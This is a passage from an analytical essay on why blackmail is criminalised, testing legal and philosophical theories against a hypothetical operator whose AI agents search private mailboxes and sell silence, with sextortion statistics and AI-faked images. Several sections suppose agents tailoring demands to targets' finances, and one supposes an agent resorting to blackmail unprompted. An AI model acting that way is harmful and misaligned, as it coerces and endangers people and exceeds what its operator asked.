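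| Kind of secret | Posner's assessment | With an agent that searches everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A crime for which the target has already been punished | Blackmail adds a penalty that the law did not intend | Former offenders could face a new demand every year |
| 2. An undetected crime | Inconclusive | The agent might find frauds that the police would miss |
| 3. A civil wrong, such as negligence | The injured person has the right to sue, and blackmail uses up money that could pay damages | The operator could collect before injured people knew they had a claim |
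| 4. A wrong done to the blackmailer | People accept some such threats, as when a deceived spouse seeks better divorce terms | Victims could search their own records for proof, but a stranger's agent has no such claim |
| 5. A disreputable act that breaks no enforced law | Inconclusive | The mailbox case could recur throughout a company |
| 6. An involuntary act or condition | Blackmail moves money without improving anyone's conduct | Illness and sexuality would become sources of income |
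| 7. Something the target did not do | Such demands should be rare, because the target can sue for defamation | Honest mistakes would add up, and an anonymous operator is hard to sue |

The argument for blackmail as law enforcement is strongest for undetected crimes. Posner objected that blackmailers would compete with the police for informers and drive up the price of information. This objection is weaker for an AI agent that reads files, because it needs fewer informers. Over-enforcement remains a problem, but for crimes that go almost entirely unpunished, a blackmailer might bring the expected penalty closer to the harm caused.

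For disreputable acts, Posner worried that blackmail would suppress gossip, which he described as a very cheap way of deterring minor wrongdoing. A blackmailer could buy a gossip's information and sell silence to the wrongdoer. This argument assumes that someone would otherwise talk. If an AI agent finds an affair nobody else suspects, there is no gossip to suppress, so the fear the agent creates might add to deterrence.

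Posner thought the case was evenly balanced and favored leaving the law alone, because he saw no point in spending political effort to change a law that nobody had shown to be inefficient. Berman accepts this as a reason not to campaign for repeal, but not as an answer to whether the ban is justified. He also notes that the list omits threats to do things other than reveal information, and demands for something other than money.

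False accusations matter more when searches are cheap. If an agent wrongly flags one person in a hundred, a million searches produce 10,000 false accusations, not counting fabricated secrets. Some innocent people might pay, since even denying an accusation can be embarrassing. The deterrence argument does not apply to them, because they have no misconduct to give up.

### Who pays and who is kept in the dark

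The threat of blackmail can deter a wrong before it happens, but afterward a blackmailer who gets paid hides the wrong from the people it harmed. If an embezzler has taken $50,000 and pays an operator $10,000 for silence, the employer is still missing $50,000 and doesn't know to look for it. Posner gives the example of a man with AIDS who deceives his sexual partners. Block and Anderson reply that someone could publish the information and sell it to anyone considering a relationship with him. But the partners, like the recipients in McAdams's argument, don't know there is any information to buy.

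Defenders could point out that an ordinary fine doesn't compensate the victim either, since it goes to the state. But a conviction is normally public, so the employer can sue for the money and dismiss the thief.

Paid non-disclosure agreements are a stronger comparison. Block and Anderson ask why paid confidentiality clauses aren't blackmail too. Hardin notes that the law protects some contracts that suppress information and resemble blackmail contracts. An employer that pays a harassed worker to keep quiet may leave the next worker unwarned, just as the administrator leaves the spouse deceived. Anyone who condemns blackmail only because it hides wrongs should also condemn such agreements.

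Unlike the operator of an agent, the harassed worker was the victim of a wrong and gives up a claim in return for the money, which puts the agreement in Posner's fourth category. Block and Anderson also point out that Posner's definition excludes a deal proposed by the target, which they call the same trade of money for silence. An agent's target will rarely propose a deal, because the target won't know that anyone has searched.

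A blackmailer also chooses targets by what they can pay. Suppose that two employees each commit a fraud that does $1,000 of harm. An agent catches nine such people in ten and charges whatever each can afford, up to $10,000:

- The wealthy employee can pay the full $10,000, so the expected penalty is $9,000.
- The poor employee can pay only $200, so the expected penalty is $180.

The penalty for the same wrong is nine times the right amount in one case and less than a fifth of it in the other. To address the low penalty, Landes and Posner considered having the state pay the blackmailer a bounty whenever an offender cannot afford the proper fine. The operator would then report the poor employee and sell silence to the wealthy one.

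Shame also distorts the penalty. Another Econlib post predicts that profitable shaming would most harm sensitive, good people who had made a mistake, while gang members who don't care what others think would escape. Tailored demands would make this worse, because an agent that reads someone's messages can estimate their shame as well as their wealth.

Blackmailers might not even want misconduct to stop. Landes and Posner compare enforcers to firms fishing on a lake, which catch more for the same effort when there are more fish. In a competitive industry, each enforcer has too little effect on the total amount of misconduct to have a reason to preserve it. But a single operator with access to a company's whole mail system would have a reason to let the company's embezzlers continue.

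The demand doesn't have to be for money. Hardin describes how federal prosecutors with evidence that Spiro Agnew, the American vice president, had taken bribes offered not to take the case to trial if he resigned. Hardin thinks that this may have been blackmail and may still have been morally right, and Block welcomes it as an argument for legalisation. But the prosecutors demanded that Agnew give up the vice presidency, whereas an operator who takes $10,000 from an embezzler leaves the embezzler working in the accounts department.

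The deterrence argument is weakest when the secret concerns illness or sexuality. Posner imagines a married man who is gay but doesn't act on it. He has told a friend, who threatens to tell his wife unless he pays. There is no misconduct for the payment to prevent. Posner expects such blackmail to make being gay more expensive. Blackmailers would also spend more on discovering and selling such secrets, and gay people would spend more on hiding them.

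Block and Anderson answer that the man values silence more than the money, and that the risk of blackmail will teach people to choose their friends more carefully. They ask why the law should favour gay people over blackmailers, when tall people pay extra for clothes and sick people pay extra for medicine. But tailors and chemists supply cloth and medicine, while the friend supplies only relief from a threat he made himself. Block and Anderson are no longer claiming that blackmail improves conduct, and have gone back to the claim that people have a right to sell silence, which depends on Block's premise about property.

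### What would count as evidence

None of these arguments shows how much wrongdoing blackmail would prevent. *Legalize Blackmail*, a forum post, used a real case to argue for legalisation. A commenter objected that there was no evidence legal blackmail would have changed the wrongdoer's behaviour, since a lawsuit and publicity hadn't.

Court records can't show whether fear of blackmail deters wrongdoing, because a theft that fear prevented leaves no record. A researcher would have to measure the wrongdoing itself, for example by auditing a random sample of expense claims. The audits could compare offices where staff had learned that outsiders were using AI agents to find secrets and blackmail people with similar offices where staff hadn't. Less fraud among the staff who knew would be some evidence of deterrence. Counting incriminating emails wouldn't work as a measure, because people might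 steal as much as before but write less about it.

The same study would have to track harmless behaviour. If fraud and messages to doctors both fell by a fifth, fear would be deterring harmless behaviour as well as fraud. The study would also need to separate fear of a blackmail demand from the general fear of being found out.

Researchers could test this in a third set of offices, where staff would know that an agent searched for fraud and reported it to the auditors. If that reduced fraud as much as the threat of blackmail did, blackmail would add nothing to deterrence. Only the reporting agent would also give the employer a chance to recover its money.

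## The view that blackmail leads to other crimes and harms

### Epstein's blackmail company

Richard Epstein (1983) argued in *Blackmail, Inc* that blackmail would make people behave worse, whereas its defenders think the fear of having to pay for silence would make them behave better. Epstein argued that targets would steal to pay the blackmailer and would go on deceiving other people to protect the secret.

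Epstein, a libertarian law professor, starts from the view that the state should punish only people who use or threaten force or fraud. Someone who offers to keep a true secret for money does neither. Epstein rejects the simplest solution, making the disclosure a crime, because telling the truth isn't force or fraud either. He therefore looks for force and fraud in what would happen if blackmail were legal.

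He imagines a company, Blackmail, Inc., that operates openly. It advertises in newspapers, offering "top dollar" for information that could humiliate people in front of their families or business associates, then charges those people for silence. *The Paradox of Blackmail (Part One)* (2012), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post that sets out the argument step by step, adds that the company takes care to become the only holder of each secret.

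Epstein concludes that blackmail is "the hand-maiden to corruption and deceit". He expects some targets to turn to crime to find the money. The company could encourage this without telling anyone to steal, by hinting that the target ought to try harder. The blog post suggests a false loan application or a dishonest insurance claim. Epstein also expects the company to coach its targets. It can charge an unfaithful husband only while his wife doesn't know, so it has a reason to show him how to hide the affair.

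In the mailbox case, the employee might take the $10,000 from a travel budget, and the administrator might then tell the employee which messages to delete. This could happen however the administrator learned of the affair, so Epstein's argument covers blackmail over secrets found by chance, which the waste theory has trouble explaining.

### Secrets that defraud nobody

Epstein assumes that the target is already defrauding the person the blackmailer threatens to tell. Berman accepts that this is true of the adulterer, but says a gay man who hasn't come out at work is defrauding nobody. An adult who wets the bed hasn't deceived anyone unless he has denied it. Most people would think that threats to reveal such secrets especially deserve punishment, but Epstein's point about coaching gives no reason to punish them.

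Epstein's point about theft still applies, because a man might steal to pay a blackmailer who threatens to reveal that he wets the bed. Berman objects that plenty of lawful businesses tempt people to steal. Some people have stolen to buy jewellery, and a jeweller who hints that a young man should stretch his budget for a ring commits no crime. If Epstein lets the state punish anyone whose business leads some customers to steal, he has given up his rule about force and fraud.

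A defender could answer that blackmail puts people under more pressure than jewellery does. The young man can buy a cheaper ring, while an employee who can't pay the blackmailer $10,000 may lose their marriage. A larger share of blackmail targets than of jewellery customers would probably steal, but this is an empirical claim, and Epstein supports it only by asking whether anyone believes that a target under such pressure would never resort to theft.

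### Invaded privacy and desperate targets

The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy proposed a different harm in 1980. He holds that the state may criminalise only immoral acts, and that it should choose which of these to criminalise by their consequences. He considers blackmail immoral, but no more so than some legal bargains. In his example, a father has only $6,000, and his son, who is dying of leukaemia, longs for a baseball signed by Babe Ruth. The owner of the last such ball asks for all $6,000.

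Murphy would leave that sale legal because he sees no workable way for courts to separate hard bargains from acceptable ones. Blackmail differs because legalizing it would give people a reason they don't have now to pry into the lives of ordinary people. Newspapers already pay for secrets about public figures, so Murphy would let a blackmailer charge a celebrity up to what a newspaper would pay. He would not allow this for public officials, because citizens often need to know what officials are hiding.

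Robinson, Cahill and Bartels note in *Competing Theories of Blackmail* that economists worry about the effort wasted on prying, while Murphy seems to regard the prying itself as bad. The difference matters for AI agents because an agent can read a thousand people's private messages with almost no effort. Most of those people may have no secret worth selling and may never receive a demand. Of the two arguments, only Murphy's counts the intrusion on them as a harm.

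The philosopher Eric Mack replied to Murphy that some boycotts are also immoral and harmful, yet most people would not ban them. Campbell (1988), in *Why Blackmail Should be Criminalized*, accepts Mack's objection even though she wants blackmail to remain a crime. Berman adds that the baseball's owner could presumably sell it for a fair price, so on Murphy's reasoning a blackmailer should be free to sell silence for a fair price too. Berman's objection damages Murphy's account of why blackmail is immoral but not his point about privacy, because even a fair price would reward prying. Accidental discoveries like the administrator's are a bigger problem for Murphy, because a ban on selling silence would not prevent them.

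Henry Smith's *The Harm in Blackmail* (1998) focuses on what targets do when they feel trapped, which Berman summarises as suicide, fraud, theft and even murder. The argument applies to the man who wets the bed as well as the embezzler, because a person can be desperate to hide something that wrongs nobody. The comparison with jewellery is also weaker for suicide than for theft, because blackmailers, unlike jewellers, make their money by frightening people.

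All three writers justify a general ban by its overall effects, which leaves some individual cases unexplained. An employee with ample savings might pay the administrator $10,000, steal nothing and recover from the fright. Robinson and colleagues left theories of this type out of their survey of public opinion because they don't address whether a particular blackmailer has done wrong.

### Which effects need a legal company

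Epstein had no such company to observe. He remarked that blackmail had seldom reached the appeal courts. The blog post's main example, based on the courtesan Harriette Wilson, is a retired courtesan who offers to leave former clients out of her memoirs if they pay. She has many targets at once only because she has known them all personally. A company that dealt in strangers' secrets would have needed informants, clerks and an address, and the police could have found it.

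An operator with AI agents could have many of the company's abilities without its staff or newspaper advertisements. Some of the effects that Epstein, Murphy and Smith describe could then occur even if blackmail remained illegal.

| Effect | Does it need blackmail to be legal? | What agents could change |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising for secrets | Yes, because the police can answer an advertisement | An agent that reads files needs fewer informants |
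| Coaching targets in deception | Partly, because the operator must expect to stay in business | Individual advice becomes cheap to give |
| Pushing targets to steal | No | Many more people receive demands |
| Prying into ordinary lives | No, if operators expect to escape punishment | People with little money become worth searching |
| Driving targets to suicide or violence | No | One operator can keep thousands of people under pressure |

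Coaching is the effect most likely to depend on the blackmailer being a legal company. Blackmail, Inc. expects to bill the same husband for years, so it guards his secret as carefully as he does. An operator who may have to disappear next week would do better to take as much as possible now. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, warns children and their families that paying rarely stops the blackmail (NCMEC 2026). That sounds more like an attempt to get money quickly than the long business relationship Epstein had in mind.

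Blackmail can lead to theft if the target can't meet the demand honestly; nothing more is needed. AI agents might reduce this risk by tailoring their demands, because an agent that has seen an employee's bank balance can ask for a sum the employee has. But the agent may also see that the employee approves the company's invoices, and count the company's money as part of what the employee can pay.

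The harm also depends on the number of demands. Suppose one target in 500 steals to pay. A blackmailer who makes 100 demands a year then causes one theft every five years, while an operator who makes 100,000 causes 200 thefts a year. The larger scale doesn't answer Berman, since jewellers have millions of customers too. A better answer is that jewellers give people something they want, while a blackmailer only removes a danger he created. Murphy can use that answer because he weighs consequences, but Epstein can't easily do so because he wants to keep the criminal law away from harmful trades that involve no force or fraud.

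### What the sextortion figures show

Criminal gangs already make such threats on a large scale in sextortion, which is extortion over sexual images. Most sextortion is not blackmail in the puzzling sense, where the threatened act is legal. For instance, distributing a sexual image of a child is a crime, so threatening to do so is extortion in the narrow sense. But the cases show what can happen when strangers threaten large numbers of people with exposure, even though the law forbids such threats.

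The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion aimed at children and teenagers that year, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. The two counts overlap, because the FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors to NCMEC. Most of NCMEC's reports come from online services, so part of the rise could reflect better detection.

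The FBI breaks down the complaints by age where it knows the age. Dividing the losses by the complaints gives the last column:

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1,297,653 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7,282,686 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8,063,178 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6,507,936 | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6,186,794 | $1,204 |
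| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14,894,547 | $2,433 |

The averages include people who paid nothing, so they are not typical payments. People under 20 made 18 per cent of these complaints but reported only 3 per cent of the losses, so measuring the harm in dollars understates how much sextortion affects teenagers. Extortion of all kinds was the most common complaint from people aged 17 or younger, accounting for 5,151 of their 13,168 complaints.

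The harm would be even smaller under the waste theory, which counts only effort, because the offender's effort shrinks if an agent sends the messages, and neither measure includes the victim's fear.

The evidence for Epstein's predictions is mixed. The FBI reports that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from asking for help, so the threat does lead people to hide things. But a frightened teenager who hides a threat from their parents isn't defrauding them. Still, where NCMEC knew who had made a public report, 94 per cent came from the child or a parent, and most came from the children themselves. That figure excludes victims who told nobody. The complaint totals also don't show how many victims stole to pay, the effect Epstein's case depends on most.

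In 2025 the FBI counted 89,129 extortion complaints, of which 1,764 referred to AI. These made up about 2 per cent of both complaints and losses ($2.9 million of $122.5 million). The true share could be higher, because victims can't easily tell whether a person or a language model wrote a threatening message, though some may also suspect AI wrongly. Similarly, the FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI is involved.

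Even if the true share were several times higher, human gangs would still have caused most of this harm without much help from AI. The trend also shows no clear sign of an effect from AI. Extortion complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 5,396 in 2023 to 12,618 in 2024, then fell to 9,111 in 2025, while AI models improved throughout.

### Demands for images and acts

Many sextortionists don't ask for money. The FBI describes offenders who get one picture of a child and then threaten to publish it, or threaten violence, unless the child sends more. Each new picture gives the offender something else to threaten with, so complying leaves the victim in a worse position.

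Berman points out that Epstein's argument about theft can't explain why demands for anything other than money should be criminal. His example is a demand for sex from a woman who wants to hide that her parents weren't married. The FBI's cases suggest that this gap is serious. Legislatures have been less narrow than Epstein's argument, and Robinson and colleagues count 33 American jurisdictions whose blackmail laws cover a broad range of demands.

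A demand for access would fit Epstein's wider claim better than a demand for money does. If the administrator demanded a password to the customer database instead of $10,000, the employee would betray the company directly, without first stealing cash, and the customers would bear much of the loss. An operator whose agents can search the database immediately would have more use for the password than the administrator would. However, the non-financial demands that the FBI describes are for images and acts.

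The worst of these involve a violent online group called 764. The FBI says that its members coerce children into self-harm, cruelty to animals and suicidal acts on live streams, and that some of the victims have died. These deaths confirm that coercion over the internet can kill, but they don't directly test Smith's claim, because it concerns targets who kill themselves to escape a threat, and in the 764 cases the offenders demand the self-harm.

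A blackmailer who wants money has a reason to keep the target alive, but that reason is weak when each target would pay very little. An operator who expects about $115 from each of several thousand teenagers loses almost no money if one of them dies. A blackmailer who talks to targets directly might notice that one was in despair and stop, out of pity or fear of a murder inquiry, but an operator who leaves the conversations to agents might never read them.

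Complaint figures are a poor way to count such deaths, because a person who dies can't file a complaint and the family may never learn about the threat. To test Smith's claim properly, investigators would have to look for demands on the phones and in the accounts of young people who had killed themselves.

### Faked images and innocent targets

With AI-made images, the offender doesn't need a secret. Ori Segal, who runs the Israeli security company Cyvore, described one such scheme in The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered sextortion scam targets high-profile Israelis and Americans*. A wealthy man in a relationship answers a video call and sees a naked woman. The criminals then use AI to change her face so that the recording seems to show him watching a 12-year-old girl, and they threaten to report him as a sex offender unless he pays. The video is harder to dismiss because the man did answer the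 call and only the face is false.

Segal says that the scheme came to light only because one man's wife was with him during the call. He guesses that many targets will pay, but the article gives no count of victims, and his company offers a tool for spotting scams. In *Компромат в три хода* ("Kompromat in three moves"), Bulgakov (2026) reports that fraudsters in Russia similarly fake compromising material with AI and use leaked personal data to target particular people. The FBI has also warned about "virtual kidnapping", in which criminals doctor images or recordings as false proof that they are holding someone captive.

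Epstein's point about coaching doesn't apply here, because the target isn't deceiving anyone. His point about theft still applies, and so does Smith's about desperation. A man who faces a false accusation of child abuse may be as frightened as one who faces a true accusation of adultery. Murphy's concern about prying applies in a different form. Segal says that criminals use LinkedIn and Facebook to find "people with something to lose", so they study the target's family and career instead of looking for misconduct.

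Faking the evidence also lets an operator profitably threaten people who have no usable secret. When a $2 search found a usable secret only one time in ten, and half the targets paid, the smallest demand worth making was $40. If an operator can fake a secret about anyone for the same $2, and half the targets still pay, that minimum falls to $4. Fewer people might pay over something they didn't do, and if only one in twenty paid, the minimum would be back at $40. Even then, anyone with a reputation or a marriage to protect could receive a demand.

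Good behaviour gives people little protection against blackmail with faked material. Segal advises people to refuse video calls from unknown numbers and to hang up at once if a call turns out to be an extortion attempt. If many people did this, some would miss calls from doctors, clients or relatives with a new phone.

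## The view that the threat itself is the wrong

In the mailbox case, most people would think the administrator had wronged the employee even if the demand led to no theft or new lies. Several theorists agree, and look for the wrong in the threat itself rather than in its consequences.

These theories were written about human blackmailers, and some of them depend on the blackmailer's motives or power. An agent version of the mailbox case tests how much those features matter. The administrator still has permission to search the mailboxes, but now has an agent do the whole job, with instructions to find secrets, demand money and tell the recipient if the target refuses. The agent finds the affair, demands $10,000 and moves on to the next mailbox. It feels no spite and has no interest in the employee, and the administrator, now its operator, never reads the messages. Any conclusion about this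 case is an inference from the theories.

### Somebody else's bargaining chip

James Lindgren's explanation starts from the three people involved in blackmail. The administrator has no quarrel with the employee, but the spouse does, and the employee pays only because of what the spouse might do. As Berman reports the theory, the blackmailer bargains for private gain with "someone else's leverage or bargaining chips".

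Lindgren's account separates blackmail from many lawful threats. A driver whose car has been hit may threaten to sue unless the other driver pays for the repairs, because the claim is the driver's own. A passer-by who knows who caused the crash and charges that person for silence is bargaining with the victim's claim. This is true whether the passer-by saw the crash by chance or went looking for one, so the account avoids the problem that accidental discoveries cause for the waste theory.

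In Berman's counterexample, Nazis threaten to march through Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors, unless the residents pay them a large sum. He assumes that this is blackmail, but the Nazis are using their own right to march. Lindgren has also conceded that the moral basis of his theory is obscure. If using the spouse's bargaining chip is wrong, it is unclear why wasting it isn't also wrong. An administrator who tells no one leaves the spouse as ignorant as one who sells silence.

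Lindgren's theory applies unchanged to blackmail by an AI agent, because it depends on whose claim the demand exploits, not on what the blackmailer feels. An agent might even exploit such claims more thoroughly than a person would, by working out whether the employee would pay most to keep the affair from the spouse, the employer or a church.

The theory fits less well where nobody has a good claim to know the secret. For example, an employee's colleagues have no right to know about an illness, so they seem to have no leverage for a blackmailer to use. When Robinson and colleagues applied the theory to a threat to post photographs of a man having sex at home, they had to treat the public as having an interest in seeing the photographs.

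### Whether the target would be better off alone

The philosopher Robert Nozick called an exchange unproductive if it meets two conditions. First, the buyer, who in blackmail is the target, is no better off than if the seller had never had anything to do with them. Second, if the seller is only promising not to do something, the seller proposed doing it solely to sell that promise. Nozick's example, like Ginsburg and Shechtman's fence, is a structure that a neighbour threatens to build only in order to be paid not to.

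Walter Block's analogy between a blackmailer and a baker fails under this test because the baker's existence makes customers better off, while the employee would have been better off if the administrator had never existed.

Berman's hardest case for Nozick involves a man who leaves his mistress. She is about to tell his wife when she sees an advertisement from a blackmail company and sells it his letters instead. The company then sells them to him. He is better off because the company exists, so the exchange may not be unproductive. Nozick knew about such complications and thought it was not worth the effort to exclude them precisely.

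There are also unproductive exchanges that nobody would punish. A man announces at work that his daughter is selling Girl Scout cookies, and a colleague who doesn't want any buys four boxes to avoid looking mean. The colleague would rather the father had never mentioned them. Berman suspects that Nozick never meant unproductiveness to be enough to make an exchange a crime, and that he used the idea only to work out how much compensation a state owes people when it bans a risky activity.

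The agent's demand seems to meet both conditions. The condition that the seller threatens solely to make a sale may even be easier to prove for an agent than for a human administrator, who might also want to hurt the employee.

In an earlier article on coercion, Nozick defined a threat as a proposal that would leave someone worse off than expected, where "expected" covered both what would normally happen and what morality required. These two senses can conflict in the mailbox case. If telling the spouse is morally permissible, the employee has no moral claim to the administrator's silence, even if the administrator would normally have stayed silent.

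In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, drops the moral half and keeps only the prediction. A threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. If the act would have happened anyway, the message is an uncontrived warning. Elhauge developed the test to explain several areas of law, including why the American government could not threaten to take existing Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand the programme.

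Elhauge would forbid both kinds of blackmail, for different reasons:

- **The administrator would otherwise have said nothing.** The threat is contrived, and therefore coercive. Preventing it protects the employee and costs the spouse no information, because the spouse would have heard nothing anyway.
- **The administrator would otherwise have told the spouse.** The message is a warning, and a deal makes both the administrator and the employee better off. But it keeps the truth from the spouse, and Elhauge thinks that the interests of such third parties often outweigh those of the people making the deal.

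Someone who makes a contrived threat may still carry it out. Once the employee refuses, the administrator may tell the spouse out of anger or to protect a reputation for carrying out threats. An operator could also set a timer that sends the messages unless the money arrives. The timer makes the threat more credible, but by Elhauge's reasoning it is still contrived if the operator would not have set the timer without being able to threaten anyone.

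The test also faces hard cases, including one that Berman uses against a similar theory by the law professor Scott Altman. A man is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a collector walks up, and the man asks him for $100 for it. He would have given it away if he couldn't sell it, so his refusal to hand it over for nothing looks contrived, yet asking for $100 seems fair. Elhauge analyses refusals to sell goods separately from blackmail, but the example suggests that a proposal can be contrived without being wrong.

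The opposite problem arises when a compulsive gossip demands money to keep quiet about someone's illness. The demand is a warning, because the gossip would have revealed the illness anyway. The colleagues who would have heard about it have no strong interest in knowing, so neither of Elhauge's two reasons clearly condemns the demand.

### What an agent's logs could prove

To apply Elhauge's test to the human administrator, a court would have to guess what the administrator would have done without the chance to demand money. Elhauge says the test doesn't require a court to examine purpose, although the lack of any other reason to tell the spouse would be powerful evidence that the threat was contrived.

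An agent could leave better evidence, such as instructions to contact the recipient only after the target has refused to pay. Those instructions would show that disclosure depended on payment, though not quite what would have happened if the agent had been unable to make demands.

An investigator who had seized the agent could test whether it would have written to the spouse if it could not make demands. The investigator would run it on a copy of the mailbox with the same instructions but no ability to send demands. The test would need many runs, because an agent may act differently on each one. If it never wrote to the spouse, that would be strong evidence that disclosure served only to back the threat. This test is a suggestion, not an established forensic method, and it would fail if the provider had since changed the AI model the agent depended on.

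The operator's choices matter even more. Without the prospect of payment, the operator would probably not have set the agent searching for secrets, and price lists or payment records could help prove this. An operator might try to hide this motive by also instructing the agent to inform every deceived spouse as a public service, but the logs would show whether the agent had ever told a spouse without first asking for money. Even a sincere instruction would not excuse the operator, because selling silence would then deprive spouses of information they would otherwise have received.

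McAdams's observation that people rarely gossip about strangers supports the same conclusion. If an operator's only reason to reveal thousands of strangers' secrets is to make people pay, nearly all the threats are contrived.

### Power that lasts after the payment

Disclosure happens once, but an administrator who has taken the $10,000 still knows about the affair and can ask for more. George Fletcher, another law professor, thinks this lasting power over the target is what makes blackmail wrong. He believes the criminal law exists mainly to prevent and undo one person's domination of another, which makes blackmail a typical crime rather than a puzzling one. His theory explains why the law might punish a threat more readily than the disclosure.

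Berman gives a counterexample in which the demand can't be repeated. A judicial nominee once smoked marijuana and isn't ashamed of it, but fears that the news would defeat the nomination. The day before the vote, someone demands $10,000 to keep quiet. The secret will be worthless after the vote, so the nominee can pay without entering a lasting relationship, yet the demand still looks like blackmail.

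Domination is also too common to be a crime by itself. Parents have power over children, employers over workers and guards over prisoners, so Fletcher needs to say what makes the blackmailer's power wrongful. When a critic pressed him on this, he answered that too many things were wrong with blackmail, including coercion, exploitation and the use of leverage that belongs to other people. Those are the claims the other theorists are arguing about.

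Domination may not require a person who dominates. Fletcher wrote that "dominance and subordination are states of anticipation". If the employee's subordination consists of waiting for the next demand, an agent that keeps the messages and writes again every month can produce it as well as a person can, even if nobody enjoys the power.

Even if domination requires being subject to another person's will, an AI agent's victim can still be dominated, because the operator can tell the agent to stop, double the price or send everything to the victim's spouse. An operator can have this power over people whose messages nobody has read, just as a landlord can have power over a thousand tenants without knowing their names.

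The case is harder if the operator dies or loses access while the agent keeps sending demands. The employee is just as afraid, but no person can release them. Fletcher could say that the employee is still dominated even though no one is dominating them, or that the operator did wrong by setting up the extortion. The second answer seems better, because someone who sets a trap is responsible for the harm it does after they leave.

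Fletcher also exempts trivial demands but does not say exactly how small a demand must be. A single demand for $50 might be too small to dominate a well-paid employee, but $50 a month for ten years would probably be enough.

### Theft by means of a smaller wrong

Leo Katz, also a law professor, explains blackmail with a story about two burglars. The first threatens to beat a man unless he gives up the combination to his safe. The man would rather take the beating than lose the keepsakes inside, so the burglar beats him savagely and leaves. The next night a second burglar makes the same threat and gets the same answer, but then notices the combination on a scrap of paper and empties the safe. Although the victim minded the theft more than the beating, Katz argues that the law would and should punish the first burglar more severely.

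Katz concludes that when a wrongdoer makes someone choose between two wrongs, the seriousness of the crime depends on what the wrongdoer did or tried to do, not on which wrong the victim preferred. Katz is replying directly to Block, who treats the target's preference for paying as proof of a fair trade. The employee may prefer losing $10,000 to being exposed, but the administrator has still taken the money by threatening a wrong, which Katz regards as a kind of theft.

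The argument works only if telling the spouse would be at least slightly immoral. Lindgren objects that Katz "merely assumes away the paradox", since blackmailers often threaten to do something they have a moral right to do. According to Robinson and colleagues, Katz answers that a disclosure made purely to retaliate for non-payment is immoral, even if the same disclosure would be fine if made for a good reason.

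An operator who gives an agent a standing instruction to expose people because they refused to pay has chosen retaliation as a policy, even though an agent without spite doesn't retaliate in the ordinary emotional sense. If Katz's theory applies to blackmail by agents at all, it applies because of the operator's choice.

### What an offer of silence reveals

Berman's theory also depends on whether the threatened disclosure would be wrong, but he explains more fully how anyone could know. His account grew out of a disagreement between the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Michael Gorr. Feinberg argued that an outsider has no duty to tell a deceived spouse and no duty to keep quiet, so threatening to tell should be legal. Gorr called this conclusion astonishing. He thought that in each case either telling or staying silent must be wrong, even if outsiders can't know which. A blackmailer proposes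 to do one or the other depending on payment, so on Gorr's view half of the proposal must be wrong.

Berman thinks Gorr was nearly right but left out the blackmailer's state of mind. Suppose someone has thought hard and is sincerely unsure whether to tell. That person could toss a coin without doing anything wrong, and it isn't obvious why letting the husband's payment decide would be worse.

His evidentiary theory runs as follows:

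1. It is wrong to harm someone knowingly without a reasonable belief, reached through serious thought, that the moral reasons permit it.
2. Telling a spouse about an affair can therefore be right when one person does it and wrong when another does.
3. Deciding responsibly whether to tell takes hard thought about the marriage, any children and what each spouse is owed. People rarely do that work unless they intend to act on the answer.
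4. Someone who offers to stay silent for money shows no such intention. The offer is evidence that this person's disclosure would be wrong, and threatening a wrong is coercion.

The theory thus removes the apparent exception to the threat principle. Disclosure may be permissible in general, but the disclosure the administrator threatens probably is not. If the administrator has concluded that the spouse ought to know, the offer of silence is wrong instead. Berman thinks the threat is usually the wrongful part, partly because a large demand shows that the blackmailer expects disclosure to do serious harm.

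Berman's first version, from 1998, relied on the blackmailer's motives, but he later relied on the blackmailer's beliefs instead. A person who knows that disclosing a secret is right may not wrong the target by disclosing it, even with a bad motive. Bad motives therefore better explain why a blackmailer deserves blame than why the threat is coercive.

In this theory, a blackmailer's demand is only probable evidence that disclosure would be wrong, and Berman describes cases where the inference fails. In one, the blackmailer is a close friend of the wife and sincerely believes she should know, but urgently needs money for a child's operation. When the husband refuses to pay, the friend tells her and feels relieved. That disclosure wasn't wrong, although the demand suggested it would be. Another blackmailer might sincerely believe that an adulterer deserves to suffer and that paying would hurt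 as much as exposure. Berman allows that this threat could be permissible, but thinks such cases are rare, since the blackmailer profits from making the punishment too large.

Applying Berman's theory to an AI agent requires deciding whose state of mind counts. The theory doesn't require spite, because Berman says that a neutral motive, such as building a reputation for carrying out threats, justifies harm no better than malice does. The operator is also not excused by never having thought about this employee. Berman holds that anyone who is aware of a moral reason against an act has a duty to think about it, so a blackmailer who hasn't done so is already at fault. An operator who tells an agent to find what people would pay to hide knows that disclosure will hurt them, even without knowing their names, so it seems fair to extend Berman's theory to that operator.

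Having the agent write a careful moral assessment before each demand would not justify the demand, because selling silence would be wrong if the agent concluded that the spouse ought to know, and threatening disclosure would be wrong if it concluded that the spouse ought not to.

Berman's theory is harder to apply when the operator asks only for ways to earn money from a mail archive and the agent resorts to blackmail unprompted. The operator has not knowingly threatened anyone, and it is disputed whether an AI agent has beliefs of the kind Berman means. The employee receives the same message, but there may be nobody whose state of mind makes it wrong, unless carelessness is enough. (Criminal intent in court is a separate matter.) Lindgren's and Elhauge's theories avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the threatener believed.

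Berman also suggests that a legislature could make it a crime to reveal a secret after threatening to reveal it. The threatened act would then be unlawful, so the legal puzzle would no longer arise, and blackmailers would face an extra penalty for carrying out their threats. In a case against an agent's operator, prosecutors could use the agent's logs to show which disclosures followed a demand.

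### What 129 people thought

Berman, Katz, Fletcher and Lindgren all appeal to moral judgments they expect readers to share. Robinson and colleagues tested those appeals on 129 people aged 18 to 58, with an average age of 25. They recruited the participants through flyers and an email list and paid them $4 each.

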